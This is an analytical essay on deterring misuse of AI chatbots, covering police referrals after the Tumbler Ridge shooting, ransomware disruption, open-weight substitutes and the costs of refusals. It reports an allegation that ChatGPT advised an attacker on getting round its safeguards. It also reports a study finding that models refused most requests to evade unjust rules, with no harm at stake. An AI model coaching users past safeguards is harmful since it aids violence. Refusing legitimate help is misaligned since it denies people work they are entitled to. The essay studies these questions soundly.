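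British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the newer claims on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases. Its lawyers argue that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The company is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

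On 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered that the attacker's chat logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes Corley describing the attacker as someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". If that is accurate, she belonged to two of the groups that are hard to deter, minors and people with mental health issues.

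According to the same story, Mother Jones reported in the autumn, relying partly on unnamed sources, that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device she made and advised her on getting round its own safeguards. If the logs confirm these allegations, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI helped her as well as failing to warn anyone. A policy on police referrals addresses only the failure to warn.

Altman has apologised for not alerting the police. The Next Web objects that OpenAI's changes since then are voluntary and that the company can reverse them at any time. The lawsuits put some pressure on OpenAI to keep the changes, but they also give it a reason to report too much, since a family can sue over a missed warning more easily than someone can sue over an unnecessary police visit.

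### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It announced the figure on 30 October and said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, how many led to an arrest, or how many it had made in earlier quarters.

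Without earlier figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether referrals rose. A rise could mean that the company had become better at finding dangerous people, that it had lowered its threshold, or that more people were using ChatGPT. The lack of data on outcomes matters more. If one referral in four concerned a real plan, OpenAI alerted the police to about 50 planned attacks in three months. If only one in 100 did, it alerted them to two, and reported almost 200 people for attacks they were never going to carry out.

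OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence. One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, accused of telling ChatGPT over two months about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Through his lawyer, he denies guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

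He was arrested around 20 June, judging by the dates, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the quarter it was meant to illustrate. The case does show that the system can work across a border when the other country cooperates. The referral may have saved a child's life or jailed a man for dark talk, and a trial is the best chance of finding out which. Either way, the lawyer's complaint seems reasonable, because a court judging whether somebody meant what they wrote would want to know whether the chatbot had encouraged it.

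The other story, from a Florida television station, is about cyberstalking.

OpenAI makes far more reports about child abuse material than about violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports to the US clearing house NCMEC for January to June 2026, which is around 63,000 a quarter, or some 300 for every violence referral. Much of the gap comes from differences in the evidence. Possessing an abuse image is itself a crime, and software can recognise a known image. A conversation about shooting people may be material for a crime novel or someone venting after a bad day, so somebody has to judge what it means.

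The policy would be much easier to assess if OpenAI's promised safety reports gave the number of referrals by country, what the police found in each case, and how many cases turned out to be harmless. That would require police forces to tell OpenAI what happened, and some won't while an investigation is open.

### False alarms and private conversations

Even a very accurate system will report many harmless people. To take invented numbers, suppose 800 million people use a chatbot and 80 of them are planning an attack. The software catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags one in 100,000 other users, so it flags 72 planners and about 8,000 other people. Human reviewers then pass on 80 per cent of the real cases and 5 per cent of the others, so the police receive reports on about 58 planners and 400 harmless people.

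Whether one in eight is good enough depends on what the police do. If an attack is as bad as 10,000 mistaken police visits, and the police stop half of the attackers they hear about, a referral is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real plan exceeds about 1 in 5,000. On those figures, OpenAI should refer everything its software flags to the police.

That conclusion is too quick, because officers who received 8,000 reports for every 72 real ones would soon stop taking them seriously, and the chance of stopping an attack would fall well below half. A mistaken visit can also be much worse than an awkward chat, particularly if armed officers arrive expecting a gunman. And people who learn that their conversations may reach the police will stop telling a chatbot certain things. Some of them will be troubled people who might have accepted help, and others will be attackers whom the system can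 detect only if they reveal their plans.

OpenAI has said that the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause is a reason for caution. Michael German, a former FBI agent who campaigns for civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that police have often mishandled the reports they received. He still thinks AI companies should be liable when their products encourage people to do harm, so he wants them held responsible more for how their models behave than for how they monitor users.

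A threat assessment leader in American law enforcement replied that institutions talk themselves out of reporting by dwelling on the risk of being wrong, and that by the time they have documented and debated a concern, they already know enough to tell somebody. The practitioners' best point is that a company sees only what a person types, while a trained threat assessment team can find out whether the person owns a gun, has lost a job or has frightened a teacher. Such a team can also close most cases without an arrest, so a company could refer cases to it at a lower threshold than it uses for an emergency call, though many places have no such team.

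OpenAI's rules have also left a gap for suicidal users who plan attacks. In August 2025 it said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. That is sensible for most suicidal people, who are no danger to anyone else. But many mass attackers are suicidal, so reviewers who treat a conversation as a self-harm case need to keep looking for signs of a plan to hurt others.

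Canada's government wants to replace some of this discretion with rules. It introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, and DLA Piper (2026) outlines the bill's new duties for chatbots and the regulator that would enforce them. Under section 51 of the text published by the Parliament of Canada, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation at once if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure somebody, and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Section 17 would require the regulator to write guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). These would apply where there are reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury. Unlike OpenAI's test, this wording does not include "imminent".

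Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal group, argues in an Epoch Times article that the bill would make companies monitor everything. Because the duties are vague and the penalties reach up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, he says, companies would send the police false positives to be safe. Officers would then read private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain.

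The bill partly addresses Neilson's concerns. Under section 12, nothing in the bill requires a company to search proactively for harmful content, and section 18 requires the regulator to consider privacy when writing the guidelines. But a company can't interrupt a threat it hasn't detected, so section 51 requires some form of monitoring despite section 12. The model could detect threats as it reads each message to answer it, with no employee involved. His worry about incentives is harder to address, because Parliament would penalise companies for too little caution but not for too much.

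The bill is not yet law, and howardalaw (2026) expects the committee to turn to amendments in the new year (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*).

### Naming people whom no court can try

Governments also act against people they have little hope of arresting. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies in the United States, and more indictments of Chinese hackers followed. In a 2018 article for the website Lawfare, *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams argued that the policy had not worked, because the theft of commercial secrets had continued.

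That is a fair test of deterrence, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the charges. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had been falling since mid-2014, shortly after the first indictment. It gave several possible reasons, including a reorganisation of China's armed forces. In 2015, under the threat of American sanctions, the two governments also agreed not to steal trade secrets, although American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. If anything deterred Beijing, it was more likely the threat of sanctions than the prospect of five officers standing trial in the United States.

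An indictment can still restrict the person it names. In the first section's example, a fraudster abroad stood to gain 500 and faced an expected cost of 20. If investigators identify one such fraudster in ten, and being named costs that person 5,000 in lost travel and legitimate work, the expected cost rises by 500, to 520, which is just enough to deter the fraud. An indictment wouldn't deter a military hacker, whose employer pays him whether or not he is indicted and may not let him travel anyway.

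Publicity also makes a suspect harder to catch, because it warns him not to travel. American prosecutors charged the Russian hacker Roman Seleznev in secret in 2011. American agents arrested him in 2014 while he was on holiday in the Maldives, and a judge later sentenced him to 27 years. Prosecutors therefore have to choose between shaming a suspect publicly and keeping the charges secret to improve their chances of arresting him.

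Sanctions work mainly by influencing people other than their target. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands payment to release them, may not care that the US Treasury has sanctioned its leader, but the victim's lawyers and insurers care a great deal because paying him could break the law. The Russian gang Evil Corp responded to US sanctions imposed in 2019 by renaming its software and later by using another gang's, so that victims would not know whom they were paying. The sanctions had evidently hurt the gang, since it made this effort to evade them.

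### Disrupting ransomware gangs

The best evidence on criminals who cannot be extradited comes from ransomware. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and other forces took over the systems of LockBit, then the most active ransomware gang. LockBit works as a franchise, and its "affiliates" carry out the attacks. The police posted messages on the affiliates' login pages telling them they had been identified. In May the authorities named and sanctioned the Russian they believed to be LockBit's leader.

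LockBit had a new site running within a week. But the British agency reported that monthly LockBit attacks in the UK fell by 73 per cent and that active affiliates dropped from 194 to 69. The agency was assessing its own operation, and affiliates who left LockBit could join other gangs. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that total ransomware payments fell by 35 per cent in 2024, from $1.25 billion to about $814 million. More victims were refusing to pay by then, so police action was not the only cause of the fall.

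The damage to LockBit seems to have lasted, unlike the effects of the booter seizures, which faded within weeks. This may be because a franchise depends on its affiliates' trust. Even if an affiliate lives somewhere safe from arrest, he has good reason to leave once he learns that the police have read the gang's records, because the gang may no longer be able to protect his identity or money.

Disruption can also push criminals towards more harmful attacks. After the FBI seized the BlackCat gang's sites in December 2023, the gang's administrator encouraged affiliates to attack hospitals. American agencies then found that healthcare organisations were the gang's most frequent victims.

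The FBI's operation against another gang, Hive, helped victims without needing to deter the attackers. Agents secretly entered Hive's network in July 2022 and spent seven months passing decryption keys to its victims. They helped more than 300 organisations that were under attack at the time, which avoided $130 million in ransom demands, according to the US Justice Department. This was the cross-border equivalent of reaching an attacker before he acts. An AI developer is well placed to do something similar, because it can sometimes see whom a user is attacking and warn the target.

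### Suing the resellers

Microsoft has sued people who resold access to its AI services. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, used customers' login keys that had leaked online to get into Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, and altered the service to produce forbidden content. It sold the access with instructions, and buyers made sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

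Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in Virginia in December 2024. The court let it seize a website central to the operation. The seizure cut off access and provided evidence about who was behind the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names because of possible criminal investigations.

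A judgment for damages would be hard to collect in Iran, but the seizure didn't require the defendants' cooperation because the court had jurisdiction over the companies that control internet addresses. According to Microsoft, members of the group began blaming one another soon after the suit became public, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse other members. Those people were plainly worried, even though most of the named defendants lived outside the United States.

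Microsoft did not publish counts of abusive requests from before and after the seizure, so it is unclear how much misuse the suit prevented or how quickly other resellers took over the customers. A suit also takes months of legal work, which makes sense against a reseller who supplies many misusers but hardly against each individual misuser.

### What developers report about foreign operators

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports on foreign users they have banned. In February 2026 OpenAI described accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and people posing as law firms and American officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Several operators used ChatGPT alongside other tools.

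ChatGPT refused to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the user also asked it to edit status reports describing a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI thought the effort was large and well funded. Losing a chatbot that edits reports would barely slow an operation of that size, but the public learned that the operation existed, as did the dissidents and politicians it targeted.

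In a more urgent case in 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. It believed the Chinese state was sponsoring the group, and a few of the attempts succeeded. Over ten days Anthropic worked out how far the operation went, banned accounts as it found them, and told the affected organisations and the authorities. A ban alone would have left the successful intrusions in place, but the warnings allowed the victims to remove the intruders, regardless of who they were or whether any court could reach them.

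These reports cover only the operators whom the companies caught and chose to describe, and they rarely include what the banned users did next. Rival developers could help find out by sharing technical traces, such as the addresses and payment details behind a banned account, and counting how many of these traces appear on their own services within a month.

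## Do refusals stop the people whom punishment misses?

A refusal doesn't depend on fear, so in principle it works as well on a man who expects to die as on anybody else. It stops him if he then gives up, but not if he gets the same help from another model, a website or a friend. In the earlier algebra, a growing share of undeterrable people strengthens the case for refusals only if R, the fraction of them whom refusals stop, exceeds (1 − d)r. Criminologists have spent decades studying a similar question, whether a burglar who finds a locked gate gives up or tries another house.

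### When a method disappears

In the early 1960s household gas in Britain contained carbon monoxide, and in 1963 gas accounted for 40 per cent of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide, and by 1975 gas accounted for almost none. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that total annual suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries.

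The threat of punishment does not deter somebody who intends to die, yet losing one method seems to have stopped many such people. We can roughly estimate R from the totals. Gas caused about 2,290 deaths in 1963. If those deaths had vanished and nothing else had changed, the 1975 total would have been about 3,430. The actual total was some 265 higher. If all 265 were people who had switched to another method, about 12 per cent switched, and R was about 0.88.

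That estimate assumes that deaths by other methods would otherwise have stayed level. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group while suicides by other methods generally rose, which could mean that people were switching. But Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found that suicides by other methods correlated with unemployment at 0.88 from 1955 to 1980. Unemployment was rising for much of that time, so some of the increase might have happened anyway, in which case fewer people switched and R was higher. However, two figures that both rise for years will often correlate, and Kreitman and Platt thought the link with unemployment was probably indirect.

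Scotland and the Netherlands made the same change to their gas, but it had a smaller effect on their overall suicide rates than in England and Wales. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, concluded that a general rise in suicide had hidden the benefit in both countries, but they could not rule out that people had switched methods. England and Wales may be the most favourable case, so 0.88 may not be a typical value of R, even for suicide.

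Clarke and Mayhew argue that people attempt suicide when their moral restraints weaken and they have a method at hand that is neither too difficult nor too repugnant. For many people, gas was the only such method. Similarly, a teenager might attack a company only if a chatbot made it easy.

But the comparison with AI makes refusals look better than they are. The change covered the whole public gas supply, so nobody could buy the old kind from another company, whereas someone whom ChatGPT refuses can immediately open another chatbot. The change also barely affected lawful users, who could cook just as well with the new gas. Developers can rarely remove the dangerous part of an answer without making it less useful to lawful users.

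### How often offenders go elsewhere

Gas is one case, and people in a suicidal crisis are unlike most offenders. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that changed the surroundings to make a particular crime harder to commit. Of the 574 observations in those evaluations, 26 per cent showed displacement, meaning that the crime just moved, as many critics of such projects assume it does. Another 27 per cent showed the opposite, called diffusion of benefits, where crime also falls in places or categories that the project did not target.

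The 26 per cent figure means that some crime moved in about a quarter of the comparisons, not that a quarter of crimes moved. The amount that moved could have been small or large. A guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which advises police forces, says that when displacement occurs, it tends to be smaller than the reduction in crime. For example, a project that prevents 100 burglaries on one estate might cause 30 more on the next, for a net reduction of 70.

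An evaluation can detect only the kinds of displacement it measures, so a burglar who switched to credit card fraud would probably count as a success. Moving is also harder for a burglar than for a chatbot user, because the burglar has to find another street, learn when people are out and carry the goods home. I would therefore treat these results as good evidence that displacement isn't automatic, but I wouldn't rely on them to estimate how much to expect online.

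### When somebody profits from a substitute

In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of methamphetamine ingredients. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened to the market and its customers.

| Measure | Change after the disruption |
|---|---|
| Price | Tripled |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% |
| Treatment admissions | Fell 35% |
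| Use among people under arrest | Fell 55% |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% |

The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests had nearly returned to theirs within 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, even while the drug was scarce.

The ingredient controls had a large effect on people who were already breaking the law despite the threat of prison. But the tripled price rewarded anyone who could find another source, and presumably somebody did. Nobody had made money from poisonous gas in people's kitchens, so nobody had a reason to bring it back. That difference may explain much of why the effect of removing the gas lasted while the effect of the ingredient controls faded. It is also a reason to expect refusals to lose their effect faster against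 fraud and ransomware, which support a trade in criminal tools, than against a boy who wants a fake nude of a classmate.

A temporary effect still has value. Hospital admissions stayed below their old level for many months, and the people who avoided admission were better off even though the market recovered.

### Teenagers who got help from ChatGPT

Three Japanese cases show how some young misusers have used a chatbot. In February 2025 Tokyo police arrested boys aged 14, 15 and 16 over an attack on the phone company Rakuten Mobile. According to AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025), they allegedly used ChatGPT to develop a program that logged in with other people's details and took out phone contracts. They had bought more than 3.3 billion IDs and passwords from someone they met on Telegram. They reportedly sold at least 2,500 contracts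 for about 7.5 million yen ($50,000) in cryptocurrency. Automaton's *School students arrested in Japan for using ChatGPT*, citing the Yomiuri newspaper, says the program was home-made and that ChatGPT made it more efficient.

In January 2025, somebody took about 7.25 million membership records from Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that police served a warrant that December on a 17-year-old from Osaka, who admitted the charges. He had built his program with ChatGPT. He had been programming since elementary school, had won an award in a cybersecurity contest, and told investigators that finding weaknesses was fun. He had announced the attack beforehand and reported its success live on social media, which suggests he had little fear of the police.

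The youngest of the boys who apparently acted alone was 15. Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* reports that on the evening of 4 November 2025 he cancelled 46,812 accounts on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service, using a program he had made with ChatGPT. He too had learned to program in elementary school, and he found the flaw himself by studying the service's data traffic. The company blocked him, but he came back about 30 times from different internet addresses. According to Antoniuk's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service*, the company had to suspend the service for more than a month. Police first arrested him the following June, for logging in to somebody else's account.

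Refusals did not prevent any of these attacks. That doesn't show that R is low, because prevented attacks don't make the news. Suppose 1,000 teenagers ask a chatbot for help with an attack, refusals stop 990 of them, and police catch three of the other ten. Newspapers would report three cases in which refusals failed and none of the 990 in which they worked. If refusals had stopped only ten and police had caught three of the other 990, newspapers would still report just three failures.

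The cases are more useful as evidence of what kind of person gets past refusals. At least two of the boys were already good programmers, and both persisted. A beginner who gave up at the first refusal would not have been arrested, so the arrests are poor evidence of how skilled the typical teenage misuser is.

### What a refusal would have changed

The Bandai case shows how hard it can be to say what a refusal would have prevented. The Asahi Shimbun's *Teen accused of deleting 46,000 anime accounts* quotes the boy as saying that he wrote the code for cancelling accounts himself. It ran slowly, so he asked ChatGPT to help him complete it in another programming language. If that's right, he had a working attack before ChatGPT helped him.

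A refusal might still have reduced the damage. He cancelled the accounts in 3 hours and 46 minutes, or about 207 a minute. If his own version had run at a quarter of that speed, it would have cancelled about 11,700 in the same time, and the company would have had longer to react. In the earlier algebra he would still count as someone refusals failed to stop, even though he would have done only a quarter of the harm. R can therefore understate the value of refusals when the model mainly makes an attack bigger or faster.

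But a model would have needed a reason to refuse. Programmers constantly ask for code in a different language, and a program that closes an account may look ordinary. An assault in Tokyo is an even clearer example. According to OECD's *ChatGPT Used to Set Extortion Amount in Violent Assault by Japanese Teens* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, five teenagers broke a student's nose, asked ChatGPT how large a settlement to demand, and then asked the student for 150,000 yen. Accident victims and their families ask much the same question, and the attackers could have chosen an amount themselves if ChatGPT had not answered.

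Refusals also can't stop people from using a working program that a skilled user has shared with them. In July 2026, police arrested an 18-year-old over the Kaikatsu attack, and Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026) reports that the program had circulated in a group chat. He allegedly sent more than 7.24 million fraudulent commands to the company's server, though he denies part of the allegations. Authorities believe that others may have taken part, including a boy who was in the sixth grade at the time. A child that age might well have given up if a chatbot had refused him, but he wouldn't have needed to ask one. R therefore depends on how well refusals work against the most capable member of a group, at least when the product is something people can copy.

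### Moving to a model nobody controls

A refused user can also switch to an open-weight model. How much this matters depends on how good such models are, and most recent comparisons of them concern hacking.

In October 2026, Barry compared open and closed models for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The best closed models in October scored 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

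Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests in the summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier, although nobody was defending the network. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so their results don't show that the gap widened between the summer and October.

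The gap looks smaller for general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. General ability may matter more than hacking scores to someone who wants to write romance scams.

A refusal by a leading developer therefore has the most effect on requests that only the newest models can handle. By October, refusing a request that an April model could handle did little to stop a group that can run its own model. Refusing requests that need newer abilities delays such a group by perhaps half a year. AISI calls this delay a preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses. If defenders fixed half of the flaws that a gang would have used, the delay would permanently prevent some attacks,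 even though the gang eventually got an equally good model.

Switching also makes enforcement harder. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor or ban the people who use them. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Only 21.2 per cent of the models' information pages mentioned an acceptable-use policy, and developers often have no practical way to find out whether anybody breaks one. If a refusal sends a fraudster to an open-weight model, the developer may therefore lose the chance to identify him, and investigators may lose requests that could have led them to his victims.

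However, many people who use open-weight models rent them from a hosting company instead of running them at home. That company could in principle monitor use itself and refuse customers.

### What criminals choose

Criminals could use open-weight models for much of what they do, but most still seem to prefer the well-known chatbots. In July 2026, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reported that Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thought hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT. He said open models required significant technical expertise and computing resources.

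Hackers may prefer Claude and ChatGPT because switching is hard, in which case a refusal stops some of the people who can't manage it. Or they may stay because the two models give them most of what they want, in which case refusals aren't stopping them. Walton's remark supports the first explanation, but he is one analyst describing what he sees, and he didn't measure how many refused users gave up.

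The obstacle is also getting smaller. AISI estimates that a long attack run cost about $85 with either of two older Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. At these prices, computing is no barrier to anyone willing to rent it. Axios reports that underground marketplaces sell altered versions of leading models, home-grown models and ready-made hacking services. A person who can't set up a model can pay someone who can, much as a teenager with no technical skill can order a booter attack for a few dollars.

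In the recent JadePuffer ransomware attack, a single hacker had AI agents write the attack code, steal data and negotiate with the victim. A specialist at Sysdig, the security company that found the attack, told Axios that somebody with no ransomware skills might be able to do the same. Walton said the attack had odd mistakes, including a payment address that the AI may have made up. If so, the hacker could not have collected a ransom through that address, but the attack still damaged the victim's systems.

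State-backed groups seem to have little trouble finding alternatives when a model refuses, so one refusal is only an inconvenience to them. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) describes a Chinese user who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. Those reports mentioned plans for a large influence operation that would run partly on Chinese open-weight models.

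Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that they change the danger as much as many people feared. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he notes that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public evidence of new harm. An attacker who finds a flaw still has to get a victim to the right website or gain access to the right network. He largely stood by this view at the end of October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, but said he was nervous about it. A month is a short time to detect harm, given that police in the Bandai case took about seven months to make their first arrest.

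If Lambert is right, the argument weakens the case for refusals as well as the case against open models. If a model's help makes little difference to whether an attack succeeds, refusing to help can't prevent many attacks.

### Impulsive users and organised groups

Displacement has two parts. After a refusal, a person has to still want to go ahead, and then has to find a substitute that is good enough. If k is the chance that the person persists and a is the chance that somebody who persists finds a substitute, then

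R = 1 − k × a

The figures below are invented, but they show how far R could differ between people who are equally hard to deter.

| Person | Chance of persisting (k) | Chance of finding a substitute (a) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive teenager with no technical skill | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| Skilled young hacker | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| Organised fraud ring | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The impulsive teenager has about the same R as the rough estimate from British gas, for similar reasons. Many such people act on a mood, which may pass before they find an alternative to the easy way. The fall in Grok's output after the January restrictions fits this, since many of its users seem to have been joining in a craze. The Bandai boy belongs in the second row. He got round the company's block about 30 times in one evening, and there's no reason to think a chatbot's refusal would have discouraged him more.

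Like the methamphetamine suppliers, the fraud ring earns money from the activity, has time, and can pay for a substitute. More rings like this could still strengthen the case for refusals, because in the earlier example with acts ten times as harmful, R had to exceed only 0.02.

An attacker who expects to die could belong in any row. Somebody in a sudden crisis may give up as readily as the impulsive teenager, while a man who has planned for months will probably look for help elsewhere. The gas study is encouraging about the first kind of person but provides little evidence about the second. A refusal could still delay a determined attacker by days, which would matter if a family member or the police were already worried about him.

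Age and skill will keep switching places in this table as tools get easier to use. Better open-weight models raise *a* for everybody, but most for people who had no substitute before. If a 14-year-old can one day install an unrestricted model on a phone as easily as a game, only *k* will keep *R* above zero for him.

### What refusals cost everybody else

Safety training also makes models refuse harmless requests. One test set contains 250 questions that sound dangerous but are safe, such as one about Harry Potter's criminal history. A model may also refuse a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

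A 2025 study by Cui and colleagues, cited in *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), compared 32 models using 80,000 prompts. The models that refused the most harmful requests also tended to refuse the most harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A developer that makes its model refuse more requests to catch more misusers should therefore expect to turn away more lawful users, unless it also gets better at telling the two groups apart.

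The correlation describes differences between models, so it doesn't prove that one model can't improve on both counts. Pattison and colleagues call the trade-off apparently structural in their introduction, but they later describe over-refusal as a calibration problem that technical methods can reduce. Anthropic's reduction in one model's biology blocks fits the second view better.

Their own experiment tested how models respond to people who want to get round rules, which those harmless questions can't test. They had a model write 1,290 short requests for help, most of them involving a rule that was unjust, absurd or wrongly applied. For example, a tenant might face a housing policy that discriminates against families, or an employee might face a workplace rule that the employer had changed retroactively. Automated checks and human reviewers removed unsuitable cases. Eighteen configurations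 of models from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, then answered the requests, and another model classified the answers without being told which model had written them.

The models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests to evade a bad rule. They refused even when helping would have required no dangerous knowledge. In 57.5 per cent of cases they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience, but they generally still wouldn't help.

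This rate does not apply to ordinary users, because the researchers chose requests that involve breaking a rule and wrote them so that a model had to either help or decline. People also disagree about which rules are absurd, and a company has some reason to be cautious when it hears only the tenant's side. The models date from early 2026, and developers have since replaced several. Still, the result shows that a model can refuse because a request sounds like wrongdoing, regardless of how much harm an answer could do. Such refusals hurt people with a harsh landlord or an authoritarian government and do nothing to hinder gangs of fraudsters.

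### Requests that are cheap or expensive to refuse

In the earlier figures, a typical act does 500 units of harm and a wrongly refused user loses 40, so stopping one act justifies refusing up to 12.5 honest people. A refused misuser might find another way, so refusing one justifies refusing only 12.5 × R honest people, where R is the chance that the refusal stops the act. That is 11 honest people for the impulsive teenager, about two for the skilled hacker, and fewer than one for the fraud ring. If the ring's acts are ten times as harmful, its number rises to about six.

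A developer usually can't tell which of these people is asking, but it knows what they are asking for. Few people have a good reason to undress a photograph of a real classmate, and those who are refused lose little. Many of the people who ask are probably acting on impulse and have no skill, so R may be high too, which would make refusals effective.

Requests like the Bandai boy's are at the other extreme. At a guess, thousands of programmers want code rewritten in another language for every one who is attacking a company, and the boy already had working code. A model that refused such requests would greatly harm lawful users and barely slow him down. The same is true of requests for everyday emails and questions about fair settlements.

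It is harder to decide whether to refuse requests for working attack code. Security testers need it, and refusing them leaves flaws for somebody else to find. But unskilled attackers can't easily write it themselves, so a refusal may stop beginners while professionals find a substitute. Anthropic's verification programmes are meant to stop beginners while hindering testers less. For help with a catastrophe, as before, even a small R justifies refusing many specialists.

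Open-weight models make refusals less harmful to lawful users as well as less effective against misusers, because both can switch to another model. A security researcher whom Claude refuses can download GLM-5.3 and lose an afternoon rather than the whole project. But lawful users may find it harder to switch than criminals do. A hospital's security team might have rules against unapproved software and nobody free to set up the model, while the gang attacking the hospital has neither problem.
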